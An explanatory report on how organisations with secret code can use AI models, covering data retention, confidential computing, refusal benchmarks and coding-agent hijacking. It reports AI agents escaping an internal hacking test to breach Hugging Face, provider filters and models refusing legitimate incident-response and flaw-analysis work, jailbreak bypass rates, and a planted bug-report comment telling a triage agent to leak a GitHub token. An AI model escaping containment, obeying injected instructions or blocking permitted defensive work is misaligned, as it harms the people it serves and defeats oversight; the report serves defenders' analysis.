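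In August, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia described the dispute as one over evidence. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the provider to keep the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has moved close to OpenAI's position. Gogia considered OpenAI's design feasible but thought it would be hard to verify. A customer can confirm that a record is in its own storage, but it has to trust the provider's claim that the scanning software sends out only a category and a severity.

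### Confidential computing and its hardware proof

Confidential computing is meant to replace some of this trust with a technical check. It decrypts the text inside a protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment. The chip encrypts that environment's memory and blocks access by the rest of the machine, including the administrator's account. Cryptography alone could in principle let a server compute on text it cannot read, but *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on serving language models confidentially, reports that the extra computation has so far made this impractical for large models.

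The customer needs evidence that such an environment is really there and what it is running. The procedure that supplies this evidence is called remote attestation. In a typical design it has four steps:

1. As the protected environment starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software that it loads. Changing a single byte of the software changes the fingerprint.
2. The chip signs a report that contains the fingerprint and a public encryption key created inside the environment. It signs with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
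3. The customer's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
4. If both checks succeed, it encrypts the prompt with the public key. Only the protected environment has the matching private key.

A large model runs mainly on graphics processors, so these must also support protected operation and produce proof of their state. If everything works, the provider's administrators handle only encrypted text, and the provider never has readable prompts that a court could order it to hand over.

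A matching fingerprint shows which program is running but doesn't show that the program is harmless. Attestation will succeed even if the approved software copies every prompt to a log. Someone the customer trusts therefore has to inspect the software and confirm that it produces the published fingerprint, and repeat this after every update. This may be awkward for a frontier developer, which changes its serving software often and treats it as a trade secret. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists software updates among the challenges, along with trust boundaries, incidents and appeals.

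The customer must also trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, working with the company Synkhronix, published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's memory modules and its circuit board and records the encrypted traffic. Because the encryption was deterministic, the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted text. The researchers used the patterns to recover secret keys, including attestation keys, from protected environments on Intel and AMD servers. An attacker with an attestation key can forge the signed report and make an unprotected machine look protected. The researchers showed that this could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors.

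In the same autumn, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham presented Battering RAM, an attack on older memory that used a device costing about $50. Intel and AMD exclude such physical attacks from the threats their protections cover. Both attacks require physical access to the server. A remote hacker or an ordinary administrator would not have that, but the company that owns the data centre does, and confidential computing is supposed to protect the customer from that company. Confidential computing therefore makes covert reading much harder and riskier for a provider, but not impossible.

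The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says that users of these systems must also trust network operators and abuse monitoring. Safety checks can run inside the protected environment, but their results must leave it, and the customer needs to know how much information those results contain. The essay also reports that Apple, Google and Meta already run versions of this technology.

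OpenAI presented Private Inference, its version for businesses, at its developer conference on September 29. On November 25 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes encrypted processing in isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify, alongside Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse. According to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the participating customers, the launch date or the price. Most organisations therefore cannot choose it yet, and outside researchers have little to examine.

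An organisation can already rent protected hardware and run an open-weight model on it. The cloud company would then have to break the hardware's protections to read the code, and the organisation could inspect all the software it installs. But the organisation would still be using an open-weight model, with whatever weaknesses that model has.

### Closed models on the customer's premises

Some companies will install a closed model on hardware at the customer's site. The clearest example from a frontier developer is Google, which made its Gemini models generally available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud in August 2025. This platform runs in the customer's data centre and needs no connection to Google or the internet. Google says the US government has authorised it for Secret and Top Secret work. In May 2025 the French developer Mistral released its Medium 3 model without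 publishing the weights and offered it to businesses for installation on their own servers. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but a national laboratory can negotiate terms that an ordinary company can't.

With a disconnected installation, only the customer's administrators and users can read the code, and the customer decides what to log. The provider's weights are also on the customer's premises, so Google's system uses confidential computing to prevent the customer from copying them. This also makes the customer safer, because an administrator who can't access the weights can't train the model to stop refusing requests. With an open-weight model, any administrator could do that or load an altered copy.

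A provider that receives no data cannot notice misuse across requests or respond to a stolen login, so the customer has to do both, as it would with an open-weight model. A disconnected system also gets new models and fixes only when someone brings them in, so it may fall behind the provider's API. Before paying for one, an organisation should find out which model version it would get, how often updates arrive, and whether that version works well with a coding agent.

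### Which arrangement meets which reason for secrecy

The table compares the arrangements as they stood in late November 2026.

| Arrangement | Who could read the code | How long a copy lasts | What enforces the limit | Safety monitoring that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frontier API | The provider's systems; its reviewers after a flag | Often 30 days; longer after a flag or court order | Contract | All of the provider's monitoring |
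| ZDR | The provider's systems during processing | Until processing ends, for eligible functions | Contract | Refusals, checks on single requests, account enforcement |
| Closed model in a large cloud, without developer retention | The cloud company's systems | Depends on the cloud company's terms | Contract with the cloud company | Refusals and the cloud company's checks |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | The systems that run the model, then the scanning software | 30 days in the customer's storage | Contract and the customer's keys | Checks on single requests and across requests; the customer reviews alerts |
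| Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's systems during processing, then the scanning software | Depends on the storage arrangement | Contract and, in OpenAI's storage, the customer's keys | Checks on single requests and across requests; OpenAI sees category and severity |
| Confidential computing (OpenAI's is in alpha) | Only software in the protected environment, if the hardware holds | Until processing ends, if the software stores nothing | Hardware and attestation | Checks built into the protected system |
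| Disconnected closed model on site | The customer's administrators | The customer decides | Physical control | Refusals and the customer's own monitoring |
| Open-weight model on the customer's hardware | The customer's administrators | The customer decides | Physical control | Refusals, unless someone removes them, and the customer's own monitoring |

ZDR remains the simplest option for a company worried about a court order against the provider. Newer systems in which the customer holds the records also keep readable text away from the provider's staff, but someone could demand the stored prompts from the customer or try to steal them. If the worry is that a provider might study a competitor's code, ZDR relies on the provider's promise, and confidential computing would add a technical barrier. A company that has promised a client secrecy can use any of these systems if the client agrees,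 and the client may agree more readily if the records stay in the company's own cloud account.

Regulated data still needs the appropriate legal terms under any of these designs. Anthropic now specifies which configurations of its Covered Models are included in its patient-data agreement. A defence contractor still needs the required cloud authorisation, even with ZDR or customer-held keys. Foreign administrators might still be able to access export-controlled code, even if the provider promises that its staff will not review prompts.

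A rule that code may not leave the building excludes every arrangement that uses an outside machine, even one that holds the code only briefly or protects it in hardware. An organisation under such a rule has to run the model on site. It can buy a closed model if a provider will install one and, for classified work, the government approves the installation. Otherwise it has to use an open-weight model.

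## How well do open-weight models refuse harmful requests?

An organisation that runs an open-weight model starts with one safeguard, the model's own refusals. How well they work varies greatly from model to model and with the wording of the request.

### How a model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. At that stage the model refuses almost nothing. Given the opening of an article about ransomware, it writes the rest. The developer then trains it on conversations, some of which contain harmful requests. Human raters or another model score the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If refusals of harmful requests score higher than compliant answers, the model gradually learns to refuse.

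Refusal training changes how a model responds to certain kinds of text but leaves most of what the model learned earlier in place. The model has little besides the text to go on and can't check who is typing. A request to encrypt a company's files and demand payment resembles the harmful examples from training, while a request for a program that encrypts every file in a folder doesn't, even though the two programs might be much alike.

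Evaluators measure both coverage and robustness. Coverage is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses when asked plainly. Robustness is how well those refusals hold up against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round them. A model can have good coverage but poor robustness.

A provider's classifier is a separate model, so it may catch a harmful request that the main model would answer. Suppose a jailbreak gets past the main model 20% of the time and the classifier misses 10% of those cases. Then 2% of attempts succeed, compared with 20% without the classifier. The benefit is smaller if wording that gets past the main model also tends to get past the classifier.

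A download lacks this second barrier, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals too, as CAISI notes.

### Government tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the US reference models answered 8%.

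A gap of 86 percentage points is hard to attribute to slanted grading, even though the announcement has a political tone, with the US Commerce Secretary calling the work an evaluation of American versus "adversary AI". A bigger problem in comparing open and closed models is that gpt-oss is also open-weight, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the 8% includes it. If it does, at least one open-weight model was in the better-performing group.

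The results were more mixed when CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, including sabotage and evading a company's defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because much security work is useful to both attackers and defenders. CAISI gave each model the requests without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, which CAISI measured separately because a model can appear to comply without writing anything useful.

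GLM-5.2, however, never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. CAISI used 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark. In each, the model receives a flawed version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that repairs it. It then has up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted the turns before a model refused or a safeguard blocked it.

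CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious. Whether that is a fault depends on who is asking. A company's own security team may build an exploit to learn how serious a flaw is, and would want the model to help.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI graded whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct.

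Only the US models had classifiers running, so these tests can't separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the models' training.

The non-profit SaferAI got a worse result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber work and dual-use biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. Wording may explain the difference from CAISI's results on its 30 requests, since capability benchmarks often set a technical task without stating a criminal purpose.

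The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in its cyber tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its evaluations of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but not consistently enough to stop the testers.

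Later that month the two governments assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. The agencies ran only a few cyber tests and gave no refusal rate for openly malicious requests, so K3 cannot be compared with GLM-5.2 on that measure.

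Their results do indicate what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. One test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack route through it. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps. The network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The strongest US models reached step 28.5 on average, but the agencies had switched off the system-level safeguards in the public versions.

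GLM-5.3, as released, refuses about as often as Anthropic's models do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, but its safeguards appear easier to bypass. In the most recent evaluation, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that they bypassed those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. They did this work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer.

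Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its result is also hard to compare with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was moderately robust, because CAISI used only public jailbreaks and tested an earlier model. Some of the difference may be due to how hard the testers tried to jailbreak the models.

### A larger comparison in a simulated hospital

Each of these evaluations covers only a few models. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 72 models, although on a task very different from programming. Each model controlled a robot in a simulated patient room and received 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories. The instructions included ignoring an emergency alarm and displaying a patient's health records on the room's television.

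The model could refuse or return a plan of action. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles, and the violation rate is the share that did. The instructions contained no jailbreaks, so the study measures only coverage.

The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. Individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. The table shows the average for each of the main model families and the standard deviation, which measures how much models within a family differ.

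| Model family | Developer | Weights | Mean violation rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | Closed | 13.5% | 5.9 points |
| Gemini | Google | Closed | 28.0% | 8.0 points |
| GPT | OpenAI | Closed | 36.9% | 21.1 points |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Open | 63.4% | 18.9 points |
| Gemma | Google | Open | 64.4% | 25.3 points |
| Llama | Meta | Open | 80.7% | 11.1 points |

The safer models' scores did not come from refusing everything. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one and found no overall link between obeying the harmful instructions and refusing the harmless ones, though Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of the harmless instructions.

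Much of the variation among open-weight models follows their size and age. Nakao and Takemoto fitted a regression to 45 of them, which in percentage points amounts to:

predicted violation rate = 69.2 − 10.5*s* − 13.0*t*

Here *s* is the number of standard deviations the model's size is above average on a logarithmic scale, and *t* is the same for its release date. A model one standard deviation larger and newer than average has a predicted rate of 45.7%, which is much lower than the open-weight median but almost twice the proprietary median.

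The smallest open-weight models in the study had 0.6 billion parameters, too few for a serious coding agent. An organisation that buys servers to run a large model from 2026 should therefore expect a better result than 72.8%. The proprietary models had lower violation rates across the whole range of release dates, so age alone does not explain the gap. Size might explain part of it, but developers of proprietary models rarely publish parameter counts.

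Most model families were also more likely to obey when told to delay an emergency response or change a device's settings than when told to steal supplies or smash equipment. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that the wording of instructions to steal or smash things reveals the harmful intent. This fits CAISI's tests, in which GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but complied with exploit tasks that stated no malicious purpose.

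The study has weaknesses. GPT models wrote the instructions and judged the answers, and the two researchers checked only 45 judgements by hand. Its percentages do not predict how often a coding agent will help with an attack. The ranking of the model families is probably more informative than the exact rates.

### Does the developer matter more than open weights?

Some closed models also fail to refuse harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, had a violation rate of 93.3% in the hospital study, worse than most of the open-weight models. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that work for many different forbidden requests) in two newer closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

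Open-weight models also differ from one another when tested under the same conditions. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without added classifiers, and GLM-5.2 answered the fewest sensitive biology questions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI policy, finds that safety practices vary widely between developers and between jurisdictions, and that there is no common standard for deciding when to release a model openly.

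How well a model refuses harmful requests depends on more than its developer. In the hospital study, Google's open Gemma models had more than twice the average violation rate of its closed Gemini models. Size may explain the gap, since some of the Gemma models are tiny. The regression also gives little evidence that developers differ in skill. After Nakao and Takemoto accounted for size and release date, model family explained almost none of the remaining variation among open-weight models. They call this result suggestive rather than conclusive because it rests on only four families.

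So closed models are better at refusing harmful requests on average, and much of the difference among open models may come from their size and age. But the average is a poor guide to the particular model an organisation installs, because refusal rates can vary widely within a single family, as they do for Gemma. Results for the exact model and version are more useful than the developer's reputation or the licence.

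### What weak refusals cost an organisation with vetted staff

Nakao and Takemoto point out that rules on patient data push hospitals towards models they can run locally, which were the models most likely to obey a harmful instruction. A company with secret code is in much the same position, but how much this matters depends on who can use the model.

Weak refusals do harm only when someone makes a malicious request, and a simple formula gives an idea of the scale:

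harmful answers = requests × share that are malicious × share of those the model answers

If a public help service received 50,000 requests a day, and 50 of them were malicious and used a jailbreak, R1-0528 would answer 47 of those 50 and the US reference models would answer 4, at the rates CAISI measured in 2025. An internal server for 200 vetted engineers might go for months without a malicious request, and the model's refusal rate would make no difference during that time.

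An organisation that opens its model to customers needs much stronger safeguards than one that uses it internally, because it can't vet the public and is responsible for what the model produces. It will want a guard model to check both prompts and answers.

The formula leaves out how much damage one answer can do. An insider with a grudge or an intruder with a stolen login needs only a few harmful answers. Such a person could run an open-weight model elsewhere, which limits the danger that the company's copy adds. But the company's copy may already have access to the repository and tools for running commands, and its traffic looks like ordinary work. Kimi K3's simulated attack began with access to the network, which a stolen login may also provide.

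Better refusals would only partly help. GLM-5.2 would probably refuse an intruder who announced a plan to extort the company, but an intruder doesn't need to announce it. An organisation that runs its own model should therefore treat refusals as a way to stop careless misuse, and rely on its logins, access limits and logs against anyone more determined.

Adding a warning to a model's system prompt does little to reduce violations. When Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, the average rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One small medical model, MedGemma 4B, went from refusing 7% of harmless instructions to refusing 96%. An operator who adds such a warning therefore needs to retest the model on ordinary work as well as harmful requests.

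### Can refusals survive changes to the model?

Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with the general-purpose models they came from. Seven had lower violation rates after the medical training, and the average change was too small to distinguish from chance. The UltraMedical models improved, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models got worse. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code can't predict whether the model's refusals will improve, weaken or stay the same.

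Researchers have also tried to build safeguards that survive deliberate tampering, with limited success so far. Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of these defences often report strong resistance, but outside testers undo them with far less effort than those reports suggest. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, because it leaves less hidden knowledge to recover. Several teams have used this method to reduce what models know about topics relevant to biological weapons, and the resulting models have resisted later tampering relatively well. However, an attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective, so the details seem to matter. Filtering also does not make refusals durable. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are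 closely tied to useful ones, such as offensive hacking, which is closely tied to defensive security. A model that knows nothing about how attacks work would probably also be worse at finding flaws in a company's code.

In the framework Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues accept that others can undo a published model's safety training. Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights last. This gave testers time to find problems, but it does not make the published model's refusals harder to remove.

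Buyers have little evidence for comparing how well models' refusals withstand retraining. In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported pre-release tests against deliberate retraining for harm.

A private operator only has to protect its own copy. It can let only a few administrators replace the model files, require a second person to approve each change, and repeat its refusal tests whenever somebody fine-tunes or quantises the model.

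## When do a provider's refusals block legitimate security work?

In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents that had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. When Hugging Face's security team asked frontier models to help work out what the agents had done, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

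### The Hugging Face log

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack left a log of more than 17,000 events. The team wanted AI agents to read all of it, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This required sending a model many real attack commands and pieces of exploit code. After the commercial APIs blocked these requests, the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The team says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

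When the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in the log also stayed inside the company. Any requests that a provider's filter blocked had already left it. An incident log may contain passwords and fragments of source code, so an organisation that can't send code out would have had to work in-house from the start.

The disclosure covers one team and one incident. It omits the providers' names, the number of requests they blocked, and any comparison of GLM-5.2's analysis with another model's. The claim about hours and days compares AI-assisted work with the usual kind, so it isn't evidence that GLM-5.2 was faster or better than a frontier model would have been. Cisco's security research group, Talos, writes that the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay. Most companies would probably have lost more time,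 because hosting open-weight models isn't their business.

Blocked requests may also put the account at risk. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that responders can't have their tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads or getting your account flagged". Delangue's business depends on open models, but his concern is reasonable because if a provider suspends an account during an incident, other teams that use it may lose access too.

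OpenAI (2026) replied by adding Hugging Face to its programme for verified defenders and urging others to apply. It did not say whether its own filters were among those that had blocked the team.

### Why the wording doesn't settle it

Much of what an incident responder sends to a model is text the attacker wrote. For example, a responder might paste in a logged command that copies a server's access tokens to an outside address, and ask which tokens the command could reach. A criminal who found the command online and wants to reuse it might ask the same question, and a correct answer would help both of them. Saying that the question is part of a breach investigation doesn't distinguish the responder, because the criminal could make the same claim.

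A provider's filter has to classify requests instantly, but even specialists disagree about which ones are dangerous. In *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), three security experts rated how close the answer to each of 430 requests would bring someone to a working attack. In about 18% of pairwise comparisons, one expert's rating fell in the lower-risk range and the other's in the higher-risk range.

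### What CyberDualEval measured

CyberDualEval is a benchmark of 430 tasks, most of them built from publicly known software flaws. Each task has three phases, for a total of 1,290 phases. In the analysis phase, the model looks for a flaw in some code and explains it. It then writes a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that someone can trigger the flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit that uses the flaw to do something an attacker wants. For a 2016 flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, the analysis would explain how poor error handling lets the program write outside its allotted memory. The proof of concept would crash PHP, and the exploit would let an attacker run commands on the server.

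Defenders use proofs of concept to check that a flaw is real and that a patch works, but some are almost attacks already. The experts therefore scored them from 1, for a demonstration that only triggers the bug, to 4, for one that anybody could misuse after trivial changes. Saebo and colleagues treated scores of 1 and 2 as lower-risk. On that basis, a model should answer 587 requests (all 430 analyses and 157 lower-risk proofs of concept) and refuse 703 (273 higher-risk proofs of concept and all 430 exploits). They combined the two into one score:

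refusal quality = correct compliance + correct refusal − 1

Correct compliance is the share of the 587 acceptable requests that the model answers, and correct refusal is the share of the 703 risky ones that it refuses. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that answers everything or refuses everything scores 0.

The table shows how the ten models handled proofs of concept. The last column covers the risky tasks, including exploits, where the researchers could check automatically whether the model had succeeded.

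| Model | Refused lower-risk proofs of concept | Refused higher-risk proofs of concept | Completed risky tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 93.0% | 75.8% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (closed) | 3.8% | 12.8% | 41.4% |
| GLM-5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | Almost none | Almost none | 59.3% to 63.6% |

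Five of the seven closed models refused every proof of concept and every exploit. GPT-6 Astra had the best refusal quality, 0.724, but a crude rule of answering every analysis and refusing everything else would have scored slightly higher, at 0.733 (430/587 + 1 − 1). Opus 5.5 was much stricter and answered only 37.6% of the acceptable requests. Since it refused all the proofs of concept, it must also have refused nearly half of the analyses. Opus 4.8 refused lower-risk proofs of concept more often than higher-risk ones.

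Across all 1,290 phases, GLM-5.3 refused nothing, DeepSeek refused five times and MiMo, a model from Xiaomi, refused ten times. The three completed between 61.9% and 68.2% of the acceptable tasks that the researchers could check, more than any closed model, partly because they attempted nearly everything. When Opus 5.5 answered an acceptable request, it succeeded 78.1% of the time. When only proofs of concept scored 1 counted as acceptable, Opus 5.5 beat DeepSeek by 66.2% to 63.1%. A team that mainly wants to find flaws in its own code might do well with a closed model if the filter doesn't block its requests.

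The filter is the main obstacle, because 99.5% of the closed models' refusals came from the provider's systems rather than the model itself. Some of these were fallbacks, in which the provider passes the request to a less capable model. Saebo and colleagues stopped there and recorded a refusal, although a real user might have got a useful answer from the substitute. All ten of MiMo's refusals also came from a filter, run by the company hosting the model. So an organisation that rents an open-weight model from a host may still face blocks that it would avoid on its own hardware.

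Filters can block a task at the start or after much of the work is done. Opus 4.8 had processed about 247,000 tokens on average before a filter stopped it, while GPT-6 Astra's filter nearly always acted immediately. An early block is easier to plan around than one that ends a long investigation partway through.

Explaining the purpose of a request didn't reliably help. On a subset of 50 tasks, the researchers told five models that the work was for a university course, a company's security team, an authorised penetration test (a simulated attack on a client's systems) or a benchmark. Three models' responses barely changed. Opus 5.5 answered fewer acceptable requests, down from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the explanation. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky ones, down from 54.5% to as low as 20.8%.

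Each model had only one run, so small differences may be chance. The benchmark also contains no incident logs, so it doesn't reproduce the work Hugging Face was trying to do. Saebo and colleagues don't mention using verified-access accounts, and a verified defender would probably meet fewer refusals.

### Proving who is asking

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that relax their cyber safeguards for customers who prove their identity and describe their security work. OpenAI's is called Daybreak, or Trusted Access for Cyber, and has two tiers. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue, whose uses include incident response and malware analysis, to most security teams. Daybreak Red is available only to organisations and adds penetration testing and exploit development, along with models specialised for security work.

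As of late November 2026, approval for Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, which kept their standard safeguards unless the customer had Red. The customer also has to switch Daybreak on, and OpenAI warns that some blocks remain even then.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Defense Access covers incident response and malware analysis, and Red Team Access covers penetration tests and exploit development for up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Even two days is a long wait during a breach such as the Hugging Face intrusion, which lasted about four days.

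Neither programme is open to an organisation that sends no data out, because a verified customer's requests still go to an outside machine.

An organisation that could let an outside machine process its code under zero data retention (ZDR) has more options. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, then the application form, excluded ZDR customers. Anthropic still requires data retention by default, but a customer with an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can now use the programme with ZDR for internal work. Eligible members will also be able to use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards once it is generally available. At OpenAI, customers must arrange ZDR separately from Daybreak approval. A ZDR project that uses GPT-6 Cyber, one of the specialised models, also needs Private Safety Processing.

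Some organisations with secret code may not qualify for membership. In an October version of its page, Anthropic says it is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. This could affect a defence contractor even when its export and cloud rules allow it to use an outside provider. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict security firms by limiting ordinary membership to internal work. Anthropic requires separate approval for work on a client's systems, and OpenAI directs firms with customer-facing services to a partner programme.

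The providers ask for records because confirming who someone is doesn't show what they intend to do, and somebody can still steal or misuse a verified login. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks won't prevent all misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore add technical requirements. OpenAI requires individual members to use a physical security key, and from December 15 Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys for Defense Access.

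### The same answers help an attacker

CyberDualEval also provides evidence for refusing some requests. Saebo and colleagues gave two open-weight models working proofs of concept and asked them to build exploits. With proofs of concept that the experts had scored 4, DeepSeek succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without them. MiMo improved from 21 to 26. A model that writes such a proof of concept for a defender also does much of the work an attacker would need to do.

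Cisco Talos objects that attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. A provider's filter does little to stop those for whom GLM-5.3 is good enough. But the strongest closed models got considerably further than Kimi K3 in the simulated network attack run by the UK and US governments, so filters can still keep the most capable help from people the provider doesn't know. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whom Forlini quotes, argued after the breach that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". He overlooked this difference in ability. Hugging Face, by contrast, wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

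An organisation that runs its own model faces the same problem inside its network. GLM-5.2, which never refused CAISI's exploit tasks, would help an intruder with a stolen login just as much. It would therefore be sensible to keep the incident-response model separate from the everyday coding assistant, give only the response team access, and use logins that don't depend on the systems under attack.

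### Preparing a local model

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and vet a capable model they can run themselves before an incident. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the breach for security chiefs, gives the same advice on the website of SANS, a security training institute. He writes, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." An organisation with verified access might still be blocked in the middle of the night, when nobody at the provider is available to lift the block.

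DeGrazia, in *When Frontier Models Say No*, also recommends local models for forensic work but advises against using them exclusively, because commercial tools are sometimes better. Her reservation is more credible because she teaches a course on local models. For an organisation that is allowed to use both local and hosted models, Cisco Talos suggests measuring how often the hosted model refuses security work, and describes a gateway that detects a refusal and passes the request to a model the organisation controls. Such a gateway should serve only the security team, because otherwise it would send an insider's malicious requests to the model least likely to refuse them.

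The team also needs to plan for hardware early, since Cisco Talos warns that buying graphics processors can take months. It can then rehearse with the log of an old incident whose outcome it already knows, counting the model's refusals, timing the analysis, and checking whether the model finds the stolen credentials and the attacker's route. The log should include misleading material. Lee reports that Hugging Face's responders couldn't tell stray benchmark code from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), and that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

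## How easily can hostile text turn a coding agent against its owner?

When a developer asks an agent to sort bug reports or update a library, strangers may have written much of what the agent reads. Agent hijacking is possible because the agent may mistake a stranger's instructions for its user's. The developer usually doesn't consider that this text could be hostile, unlike an incident responder who knowingly gives a model an attacker's log.

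### A bug report with hidden instructions

In July 2026 somebody filed a bug report on the public GitHub page of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Visitors saw an ordinary complaint about special characters in an API key. The raw text also contained an HTML comment, which GitHub stores but doesn't display. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports that the comment was addressed to the AI agent that checks the project's new reports for duplicates. It claimed that the agent was in maintenance mode and instructed it to run a shell command. The command would have copied the project's GitHub access token, in disguised form, to a place from which a later step might have published it.

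Such an attack can work because the harness puts the standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the bug report into one input. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* compares this with older security flaws in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Developers train models to give the user's words priority, but the model still has to distinguish those words from the rest of the input. If it fails and produces the tool call the attacker wanted, the harness runs that call with all the agent's permissions, so the attacker doesn't need a login.

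A library's documentation can carry an attack too. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a charting library, and the library's README includes an instruction for AI assistants to run a certain script before installation. Legitimate READMEs often include instructions to run scripts and commands, so even a careful model may treat this one as a normal step.

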